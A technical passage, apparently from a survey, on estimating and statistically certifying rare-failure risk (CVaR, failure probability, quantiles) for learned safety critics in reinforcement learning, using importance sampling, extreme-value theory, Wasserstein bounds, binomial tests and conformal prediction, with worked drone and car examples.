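The Gaussian is too pessimistic at 10% and far too optimistic at 0.1%. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of Gaussian critics in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the tails of these critics shrink at the wrong rate, which causes a large bias at small probabilities.

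### Sampling hard conditions on purpose

If engineers know which conditions make failures likely, they can use importance sampling, which means sampling those conditions more often and weighting each run to correct for it. The weight is the true probability of the run's conditions divided by the probability with which the engineers sampled them.

Suppose severe gusts hit 1% of runs, 10% of those runs fail, and no other runs fail. The engineers simulate a severe gust in half of the runs. Runs with a gust get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the others get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 1,000 runs there are about 50 failures instead of one. The standard error of the 1% CVaR falls from 1.1 to 0.15, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 9,200 runs instead of 480,000. The engineers must be able to produce severe gusts on demand and know how often they occur. If the true frequency is 2% rather than 1%, the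 estimated failure probability is half of what it should be.

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) automate the choice of conditions for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly. The standard CVaR version simulates a batch of runs and learns only from the worst fraction α, so with 400 runs and α = 1%, it uses four. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient to at most α times that of the standard version, which recovers the efficiency lost by discarding the other runs. The proof assumes an exact quantile and exact sampling from the tail, so the practical gain is smaller.

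Their algorithm describes the training conditions with a few adjustable parameters, such as the probability that another driver brakes hard. After every batch, it fits these parameters to the conditions of the worst runs, so the next batch is harder. It always uses at least about a fifth of the runs for this step, which lets it approach an extreme tail gradually. It draws another fifth of each batch from the original conditions to estimate the true quantile and to detect whether the worst runs now come from other conditions.

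The algorithm also addresses a failure of CVaR gradients that Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. In their test maze, a short path to the target passes a zone where a guard is present in 20% of runs and charges a random fee averaging 32 points. A longer path avoids the guard and has the better 5% CVaR. During standard training, up to half of the runs in a batch took the long path, but none of them was among the worst 5%, so the learner never used them. Most of the worst runs reached neither the guard nor the target and had identical scores. The gradient depends on differences between scores in the tail, so it was zero.

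Minimum margins can easily have a tail this flat. In the rare-failure example, 67% of batches of 400 runs contain no failure, so every run in them has M = +1. A simulator that ends each run at the moment of failure also flattens the tail, because all failures then have almost the same margin. Greenberg and colleagues address the problem by starting with α = 1 and lowering it to the target over the first 80% of training. The learner took the short path with this schedule alone and was blind to success with harder conditions alone, but it learned the long path with both.

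In a driving task with α = 1%, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The car had to follow an erratic driver who braked hard with a probability of 0.2% at each of 20 decisions, so about 4% of runs contained such an event. That is 40 times the failure rate in the example here, and training used 200,000 runs. The sampler worked less well on a third task, which had sudden peaks in demand for computer servers. Runs with exactly one peak would have been best for training, but the sampler's family of distributions could not concentrate on them. The learned policy still had a better CVaR than the baseline.

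The sampler has no effect once the policy avoids the risk. In the maze, after the learner switched to the long path, the guard's fee no longer changed any score, and the sampler drifted back to the original conditions. This is harmless if training is finished, but a safety critic may still need to estimate how dangerous the short path is.

Greenberg and colleagues clip the weights to between 1/5 and 5 to keep training stable. Clipping can be acceptable for a gradient, which only has to point in a useful direction, but it can badly distort an estimate. In the gust example, clipping would raise the weight of the failed runs from 0.02 to 0.2, which would raise the estimated failure probability from 0.1% to 1% and lower the estimated CVaR from −0.1 to −10. Their method applies to summed rewards and policy gradients, not to critics. To train a quantile critic of M on hard conditions, an engineer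 would have to multiply the training loss by the unclipped weights, because otherwise the critic would learn the tail of a distribution in which gusts are far too common.

### Using every run in the policy gradient

Luo and Delage, who add tail quantiles to the CVaR objective, don't need to control the conditions. For each run, the program draws a starting level between 0 and α and tracks how it changes as rewards arrive. A quantile critic scores each action by its effect on the quantile at the current level.

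The paper compared the methods with only 20 runs per update and ten random seeds per task. In a maze with α = 10%, the standard CVaR gradient failed because of a flat tail, while the paper's method quickly settled on the safe path. In a lunar landing task with α = 20%, landing on the right half of the ground gave a random bonus or penalty with mean zero. Only the paper's method learned to land on the left almost every time. The paper leaves open whether the quantile part of its method converges from an arbitrary start.

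These tasks test efficient learning more than learning from rare failures. The random reward arrives on every visit to the risky area, so the learner sees many bad outcomes. At a failure probability of 0.1%, 98% of batches of 20 runs contain no failure, so the learner has none to learn from even if it uses every run. The critic also has the same resolution limit as any quantile critic with midpoint levels.

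### Extrapolating with extreme-value theory

Extreme-value theory estimates events that are rarer than anything in the data from the shape of the moderately bad outcomes. Chapman and colleagues name it as one of their routes to systems too large for the exact CVaR method. The usual procedure works with the depth G = −M. It picks a threshold u, such as the depth that 10% of runs exceed, and looks at how far those runs go beyond it. For a wide class of distributions, if u is high enough,

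P(G − u > y, given that G > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale σ sets the size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how quickly they become rare. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail with no upper limit. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), and a negative ξ gives a tail that stops at a depth of u − σ/ξ. If k of K runs exceed u, the tail values for any α below k/K follow directly:

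α-quantile of G ≈ u + (σ/ξ) [ (k/(αK))^ξ − 1 ]

CVaR of G at α ≈ (α-quantile + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ), for ξ below 1

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drone flights come within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, and that their excesses look exponential (ξ = 0) with a mean of 0.2 metres. The estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × exp(−0.5/0.2), or 0.8%. The estimated 0.1% quantile of M is about −0.42 metres, and the estimated 0.1% CVaR is about −0.62 metres.

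In 1,000 flights, an event with a probability of 0.1% occurs once on average, so estimating its probability by direct counting gives a relative error of about 100%. By the usual large-sample formulas, fitting the tail reduces this error to about 47% if we know that the tail is exponential, or to about 76% if we also have to estimate ξ from the same 100 excesses. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing the shape of the tail in advance.

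Arsenault, Wang and Chapman (2022), in *Toward Scalable Risk Analysis for Stochastic Systems Using Extreme Value Theory*, tested extreme-value estimation with 20 to 99 samples from each of six known distributions, repeating each case 10,000 times. They estimated how far the worst 1% of outcomes exceed the mean, multiplied by 0.01. The extreme-value estimate had a smaller average error than the ordinary estimate when there were few samples, but a larger one when there were more.

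Part of the early advantage probably comes from the setup of the ordinary estimator. It must include at least one whole sample, and with 20 samples, each represents 5% of the probability instead of 1%. All six distributions were also continuous, which suits the theory. In an application to 20 monthly totals of sewer overflow in Canada, only two values lay above the threshold. The fitted ξ was 0.87, so the CVaR formula divides by 1 − ξ = 0.13, and a small error in ξ greatly changes the result.

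Researchers have built the same fit into reinforcement learning, mostly for financial hedging. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) uses a generalised Pareto tail in the critic, because a critic learns little about rare outcomes from ordinary sampling. *EX-DRL* (2024) also uses such a tail, with ordinary quantiles for the rest of the distribution. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) optimises the policy directly. In simulations, its method could outperform those based on the raw tail average when tail data were scarce. But the method changes one policy parameter at a time and re-estimates the CVaR after each change, which is impractical for a neural network.

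Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, remove this limit by holding the threshold fixed and differentiating the fitted CVaR with respect to all parameters at once. Their hedging policies behaved much like ordinary CVaR policies in normal markets and lost less in extreme scenarios, at every training sample size they tried. A low threshold leaves more data for the fit, but the Pareto approximation may not hold there. Their program chooses the threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests and uses the ordinary CVaR estimate if they reject the Pareto shape at every threshold.

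Gao and colleagues apply the fit to constraints on accumulated cost, and report far fewer violations during training than their baselines. Two of their choices should be re-examined before anyone uses the method for M. They set the threshold at the mean cost, which is low for a theory about extremes. They also reuse runs from older policies by multiplying each run's cost by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, which can correct the average cost but not the tail of its distribution. A failure with a margin of −10 and a ratio of 0.5 would become a failure of −5 with the same frequency, when it should remain at −10 and count half as often.

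### When the margin jumps at failure

The Pareto fit fails in the rare-failure example because every run beyond a threshold between the two outcomes has the same excess, which leaves no spread from which to estimate a shape. The theory behind the fit does not apply either. It requires the largest value in a growing sample to have a non-degenerate limiting distribution after rescaling, but here the largest value is always the failure depth once the sample includes a failure.

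A less artificial case is more dangerous. Suppose the minimum margin of safe flights is spread evenly between 0.3 and 1 metre. One flight in 1,000 enters a spin from which the drone can't recover, and its margin drops to −10. In 37% of batches of 1,000 flights, there is no spin. In those batches, the fit to the closest flights gives ξ = −1 and a tail that stops at a margin of about 0.3. This fit matches the data very well, so a goodness-of-fit test would not detect the problem. The estimated 1% CVaR is about +0.3, while the true value is about −0.73.

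Extrapolating from near misses works only if failures are more extreme versions of them. This is probably true for a drone that drifts towards a wall in gusty wind, since a slightly stronger gust turns a near miss into a light collision. It is not true for a motor that stops without warning, and for sudden failures like this, deliberately sampling the conditions that cause them is more promising.

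When near misses carry information, the critic can use it only if the margin records how close each flight came to failing. A failure indicator gives the same value to a flight that clears the wall by a centimetre and one that clears it by a metre, so the critic cannot learn which states are dangerous from 1,000 flights without a collision. A margin clipped at zero on the safe side has the same defect.

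The graded margin is better for training a quantile critic, even when the engineer has no preference among safe runs, because the critic also learns from near misses. After training, the engineer can cap the critic's outputs at zero, in the same way as they are capped at the running minimum, so that surplus margin in safe runs does not offset failures in the CVaR.

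## Which guarantees survive once the critic is learned?

### From the exact solution to the trained network

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* proves that wherever the exact solution of its equation is negative, changing the solution's sign and scale gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely. A trained critic gives no such guarantee, because the network only approximates the exact solution. The paper also proves that its algorithm converges with probability 1, but only to a locally optimal policy for a surrogate objective, so that policy may not meet the required probability. Its experiments report how often particular trained policies succeeded, but they do not establish a guarantee.

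The same distinctions apply to the CVaR of M. The theorems of Chapman and colleagues guarantee that every accepted state can meet the CVaR requirement, provided that the model is right and the calculation is exact. Rowland and colleagues' convergence theorem guarantees that a table of quantiles approaches a fixed point of the projected recursion if the updates go on forever with suitable step sizes. That fixed point can miss a rare failure, as it does with 100 quantiles and a failure probability of 0.1%. Neither result quantifies the error of a trained network.

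The contraction property does bound the network's error. If applying the discounted equation once changes the network's values by at most e at any state, applying it again changes them by at most γe, then γ²e, and so on, so the network is within e/(1 − γ) of the exact solution. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses a discount of 0.9995 in a case study. With that discount, an e of only 0.001 allows an error of up to 2, which is more than the useful range of many margins. Training also measures the change only on average, at states in the replay buffer, so it does not establish e.

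That case study uses a simulated car with five state variables, few enough to compute the true safe set on a grid. With ordinary coordinates, the learned critic wrongly labelled unsafe states as safe at a rate of 1.45%. With coordinates relative to the track, the rate was 0.22%. In both versions, it wrongly labelled safe states as unsafe at a rate of about 6%. Most systems that need a learned critic are too large for such a comparison, so Ganai and colleagues list verification of the learned solution as a separate task.

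### How an error in the distribution becomes an error in CVaR

Let X be the true minimum margin from some state and Y the margin whose distribution the critic predicts. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, prove that

|CVaR(X) − CVaR(Y)| ≤ W₁(X, Y) / α

where both CVaRs are at level α, and W₁ is the average distance between matching quantiles. The bound follows from the definition of CVaR as the average of the quantiles up to α. Even if the whole of the error lies below α, it adds up to no more than W₁, and averaging over a fraction α of the levels divides it by α.

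At α = 0.01, an average error of 0.02 therefore permits a CVaR error of 2. The error is this large when the critic is perfect for the best 99% of runs and 2 too high throughout the worst 1%. The rare-failure example of the previous section also reaches the limit. A critic that outputs +1 at every level misses a margin of −10 in 0.1% of runs, so W₁ is 0.001 × 11 = 0.011. Its CVaR at 1% is +1 instead of −0.1, an error of 1.1, which is exactly 0.011/0.01. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) likewise moves a small amount of probability a long way to prove that a related bound is tight.

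If every estimated quantile is within some distance of its true value, the estimated CVaR is within the same distance of its true value for any α. But the quantiles must then be accurate even at the most extreme levels, where a critic has the least data. In the rare-failure example, the largest quantile error is 11, so the bound on the CVaR error is also 11.

The error in a quantile can't be bounded by a constant times W₁. Suppose that M is −10 in 1.01% of runs and +1 otherwise, and that the critic predicts the same two values but gives −10 a probability of 0.99%. W₁ between the two distributions is only 0.0022, yet the true 1% quantile is −10 and the predicted one is +1. The CVaR at 1% is off by only 0.11. If the two probabilities move closer to 1% from either side, W₁ becomes arbitrarily small while the quantile error stays at 11.

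How far a given W₁ distance can lower a quantile depends on the distribution. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) quotes a formula for the worst quantile among all distributions within a given distance. By this formula, a W₁ distance of 0.002 between margin distributions can lower the 1% quantile by about 0.22 if 0.1% of runs fail, but by about 11 if 0.99% fail.

An engineer can get round this by reading the critic at a more cautious level. For any β below α,

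α-quantile of X ≥ β-quantile of Y − W₁(X, Y) / (α − β)

because between the levels β and α every critic quantile is at least the first term on the right and every true quantile is at most the left-hand side. With α = 1%, β = 0.5% and a W₁ of 0.002, the true 1% quantile is at least the critic's 0.5% quantile minus 0.4.

All these inequalities require a value for W₁, which nobody can know for a trained critic without samples of the true M. An engineer with those samples can use them to test the policy directly.

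### Counting failures in fresh runs

The engineer freezes the policy, including any critic or filter inside it, and then records K new runs, independent of one another and of the training data. If the failure probability were p, all K runs would be safe with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, which drops to 5% at about K = 3/p. So if about 3/p runs are all safe, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most p. For p = 0.1%, this takes 2,995 runs. The same bound takes about 4,700 runs if one of them fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

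*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives a general rule for bounding the failure probability from a set of runs. The 95% confidence bound is the largest failure probability at which there would still be at least a 5% chance of seeing as few failures as were observed. The rule treats the system as a black box, so a robot hand with 20 joints needs no more runs than a much simpler system. In the race-car study above, 100 trials without a failure would bound the failure probability only by about 3%.

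A quantile is just as easy to certify. With 299 runs, the lowest observed margin is a lower bound on the 1% quantile at 95% confidence, because the chance that every run misses the worst 1% of outcomes is below 5%. With 3,000 runs, the engineer can instead use the 21st lowest margin, which is usually a less pessimistic bound.

### Why a CVaR bound needs a known worst margin

Failure-free test runs alone cannot establish a lower bound on CVaR. Suppose M is +1 except in one run in 100,000, where it is −10,000. A test of 3,000 runs misses this failure 97% of the time, but the 1% CVaR is about −9. A more severe failure would lower the CVaR further without being easier to find. Vincent and colleagues point out that any such bound for CVaR or the mean therefore needs prior knowledge of the tail, such as a worst possible value.

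Let a be the worst possible margin. The distribution-free bound that they use, which Thomas and Learned-Miller published in 2019 in another form, becomes for margins

CVaR of M at α ≥ [ εa + (α − ε) A ] / α, with ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2K) )

Here 1 − δ is the confidence, and A is the average of the lowest fraction α − ε of the observed margins. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives an ε such that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true share of runs below any threshold exceeds the observed share by at most ε. The formula uses the worst case this allows, in which an unseen fraction ε of all runs has margin a. If ε is larger than α, the bound is a.

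If a = −10 and every observed margin is at least 1, the DKW bound at α = 1% and 95% confidence stays at −10 until K reaches about 15,000. It becomes non-negative only when ε is at most 0.01/11, which takes about 1.8 million runs.

Counting needs far fewer runs here. If all K runs are clean, meaning that each has a margin of at least 1, the binomial rule gives an upper bound p on the probability of a margin below 1. The worst distribution consistent with that bound puts all of this probability at −10, as in the rare-failure example, so the 1% CVaR is at least 1 − 1,100p. This is non-negative when p is at most 0.0909%, which takes 3,294 clean runs. 3,000 would not be enough, because p would be 0.0998% and the lower bound on the CVaR would be −0.10. One run below 1 would raise the requirement to about 5,200 runs. If the worst margin were −100 instead of −10, the engineer would need about 30,000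 clean runs.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Needs a worst margin? |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% quantile of M is at least 1 | 299 | No |
| The failure probability is at most 0.1% | 2,995 | No |
| The 1% CVaR is at least 0, by counting | 3,294 | Yes, −10 |
| The 1% CVaR is at least 0, by the DKW bound | 1.8 million | Yes, −10 |

The DKW inequality needs many runs because it allows the same error at every threshold, including the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest. Its ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, whereas the binomial bound after a clean test shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The binomial bound loses this advantage when many runs fall below the chosen threshold, because it counts each of them as the worst case.

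Brown's 2007 inequalities also assume bounded outcomes. The error they allow for an overly optimistic CVaR estimate grows as 1/√α, while the error for an overly pessimistic one grows as 1/α. At α = 1%, the bound on optimistic error, which is the one that matters for safety, is therefore ten times tighter, ignoring constants. The two bounds are easy to confuse because Brown wrote about losses, and *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) found that an earlier algorithm for rewards had swapped them. Brown also assumed a continuous distribution, which excludes a margin clipped at zero. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) proves a version without this assumption.

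Sometimes a physical limit sets the worst possible margin, as when a tank can hold only so much water. Otherwise the engineer can cap the margin at a chosen worst value, as Vincent and colleagues suggest for costs. The certificate then applies to the capped margin, so all failures beyond the cap count as equally bad.

An engineer who wants only a limit on the failure probability doesn't need to certify CVaR. A non-negative 1% CVaR implies a failure probability of at most 1%, but 299 runs without a failure establish that limit directly. The extra 3,000 runs needed to certify CVaR are useful only if the engineer also wants a guarantee about severity.

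Vincent and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots, using batches of 100 runs, a confidence level of 80% and a tail consisting of the worst 30% of runs. Over 1,000 repetitions, the bounds held at least 80% of the time. The experiments therefore confirm the method for a mild tail when only the starting states are random.

### What the bound covers

Vincent and colleagues prove that a policy violating the requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. They assume that the runs are independent and that the simulator reproduces the real system exactly, including its random starts and disturbances.

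If real conditions differ from the test, the engineer needs the same kind of allowance as for a wrong model. For example, if any run can be up to four times as likely in reality as in the test, the engineer must certify a limit of 0.025% in the test to guarantee 0.1% in reality, which takes about 12,000 clean runs. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) similarly bounds the CVaR of one random variable using samples of another. The limit on the discrepancy between the two has to come from outside the test.

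The certificate also averages over starts. If the engineer draws a new start for each run and certifies a failure probability of 0.1%, runs from a small region containing 0.1% of the starts could still fail every time. Certifying one particular state takes 3,000 runs from that state. Certifying many states together also requires a correction, because each test has its own chance of error. For 1,000 states at 95% joint confidence, the simplest correction is to test each one at 99.995%, which takes about 9,900 failure-free runs per state, or 9.9 million in all.

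Choosing the best of several policies requires the same correction. With ten candidates, each needs about 5,300 clean runs instead of 3,000 for the same 0.1% bound. Vincent and colleagues showed why the correction is needed with a simulated robot hand that manipulates an egg of uncertain mass and friction. The engineer can avoid the correction by choosing a policy on one set of runs and certifying it on another.

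Choosing α after seeing the results can also invalidate a quantile bound, because the bound holds only for a level fixed in advance. An engineer who tries ten levels and reports the most favourable needs 99.5% confidence at each for 95% confidence overall. The DKW bound needs no correction because it covers all levels at once. The calculation from clean runs needs none either, because it bounds the probability of a margin below the lowest observed, and that one bound gives a CVaR bound at every α.

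The old certificate no longer applies if the engineer retrains the critic, changes the filter's threshold or extends the run. A test of 100-step runs gives no bound for step 101. The engineer can't just chain several 100-step certificates to cover a longer run, because the second stretch starts where the first ended, which may be a state the test rarely sampled.

### Conformal certificates for learned reachability values

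Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on held-out data and shifts its predictions by a high quantile of those errors. Several recent papers apply it to learned reachability values. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) looks for a correction δ such that, with a chosen confidence, at most a fraction ε of the states with a learned value above δ are unsafe. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts such a δ from the learned value everywhere, which preserves the gradients its controller uses.

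In these papers, ε is a share of states, not of runs from one state. Without random disturbances, each state is either safe or unsafe under a given policy, and only the choice of state is random. The certificate in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* is easier to extend to noisy systems. The method samples starting states from the set where the learned value is at least δ, simulates one run from each, and applies the binomial rule to the number of failures. If every run has fresh disturbances, this bounds the failure probability averaged over both starting states and disturbances. An engineer who raises δ until the set passes is running several tests, so the correction for multiple tests applies.

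Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, tested a conformal correction inside a filter. A simulated car overtakes one vehicle while another approaches in the oncoming lane. The task policy ignores both vehicles, and the filter hands control to a learned safety policy when the corrected value of the next state falls to zero or below. The researchers trained five critics and calibrated each on 10,000 states, simulating the safety policy from every state to measure how far the critic had overestimated the margin. They set the correction so that it should cover 94% of the errors.

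In 50 trials, the task policy alone caused a violation 46% of the time. A filter that combined all five critics reduced this to 4%, and filtering with a single critic gave rates from 2% to 22%. With two violations in 50 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 12% at 95% confidence, so the trials show a clear improvement but don't establish that the failure rate is low.

The critic with the largest correction had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues explain that a large correction makes the filter intervene early, in states that were rare in the safety policy's training, where the policy may act unpredictably. The calibration assumes that the car will visit states like those used for calibration, but changing the switching threshold changes which states it visits. This change is a more serious problem than sampling error, which moves the coverage by only about a quarter of a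 percentage point with 10,000 calibration states. The 94% coverage also applies to a single state, not to a whole trial of up to 200 steps.

They therefore add a second stage, which runs the finished controller from fresh starts and counts violations over whole runs. From N runs with k violations, they derive a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution for the probability of a safe run. Their proof sets the conformal error rate after seeing k, which the standard theorem does not allow. The result is still usable because the distribution's 5% point equals the exact binomial bound.

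A similar correction would work for a quantile critic. For each fresh run, the engineer subtracts the final M from the 1% quantile that the critic predicted at the start. The engineer then lowers all predictions by the 99% quantile of these differences. Under a fixed policy, the final M of a new run from the same distribution falls below its corrected prediction with probability at most 1%, again averaged over starts.

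If the test runs do not include disturbances, a guarantee that covers them needs additional assumptions. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) certifies reach-avoid sets from undisturbed runs by assuming that a disturbance can push the system off its undisturbed path by no more than a known distance, which may grow with time. Gaussian gusts violate this assumption because they are unbounded. The *Unified Overview* also describes deterministic checks. One of them simulates the proposed action followed by the safety policy and surrounds the path with a tube containing every possible deviation. The filter permits the action only if the whole tube avoids failure. This gives a worst-case guarantee over a finite horizon, but it needs a model and a bounded disturbance.

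Verification can also improve the critic. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) search for regions where a learned certificate wrongly classifies states as safe, then continue training on them. This enlarged the certified regions and made certification faster on all their benchmarks. Their filter had no violations in simulated and real racing experiments, but the number of runs limits how tightly this result bounds the failure probability.

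All these certificates concern the failure probability or the error of a value. There appears to be no published certificate for the CVaR of a learned minimum margin, though methods for other problems come close. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls CVaR directly if the data are exchangeable (their order carries no information) and the loss is monotone (a more cautious setting never increases it). Tabbara and colleagues' results suggest that a safety filter can break the monotonicity condition. Their violation rates did not fall steadily as they made the switching more cautious, although with 50 trials per setting this could be due to chance.

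*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) drops the assumption of stable data. Its method adjusts decisions as losses arrive, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. Because it learns from losses that have already happened, it may suit a pond that overflows slightly several times a year but not a drone, whose first informative loss could be a crash.
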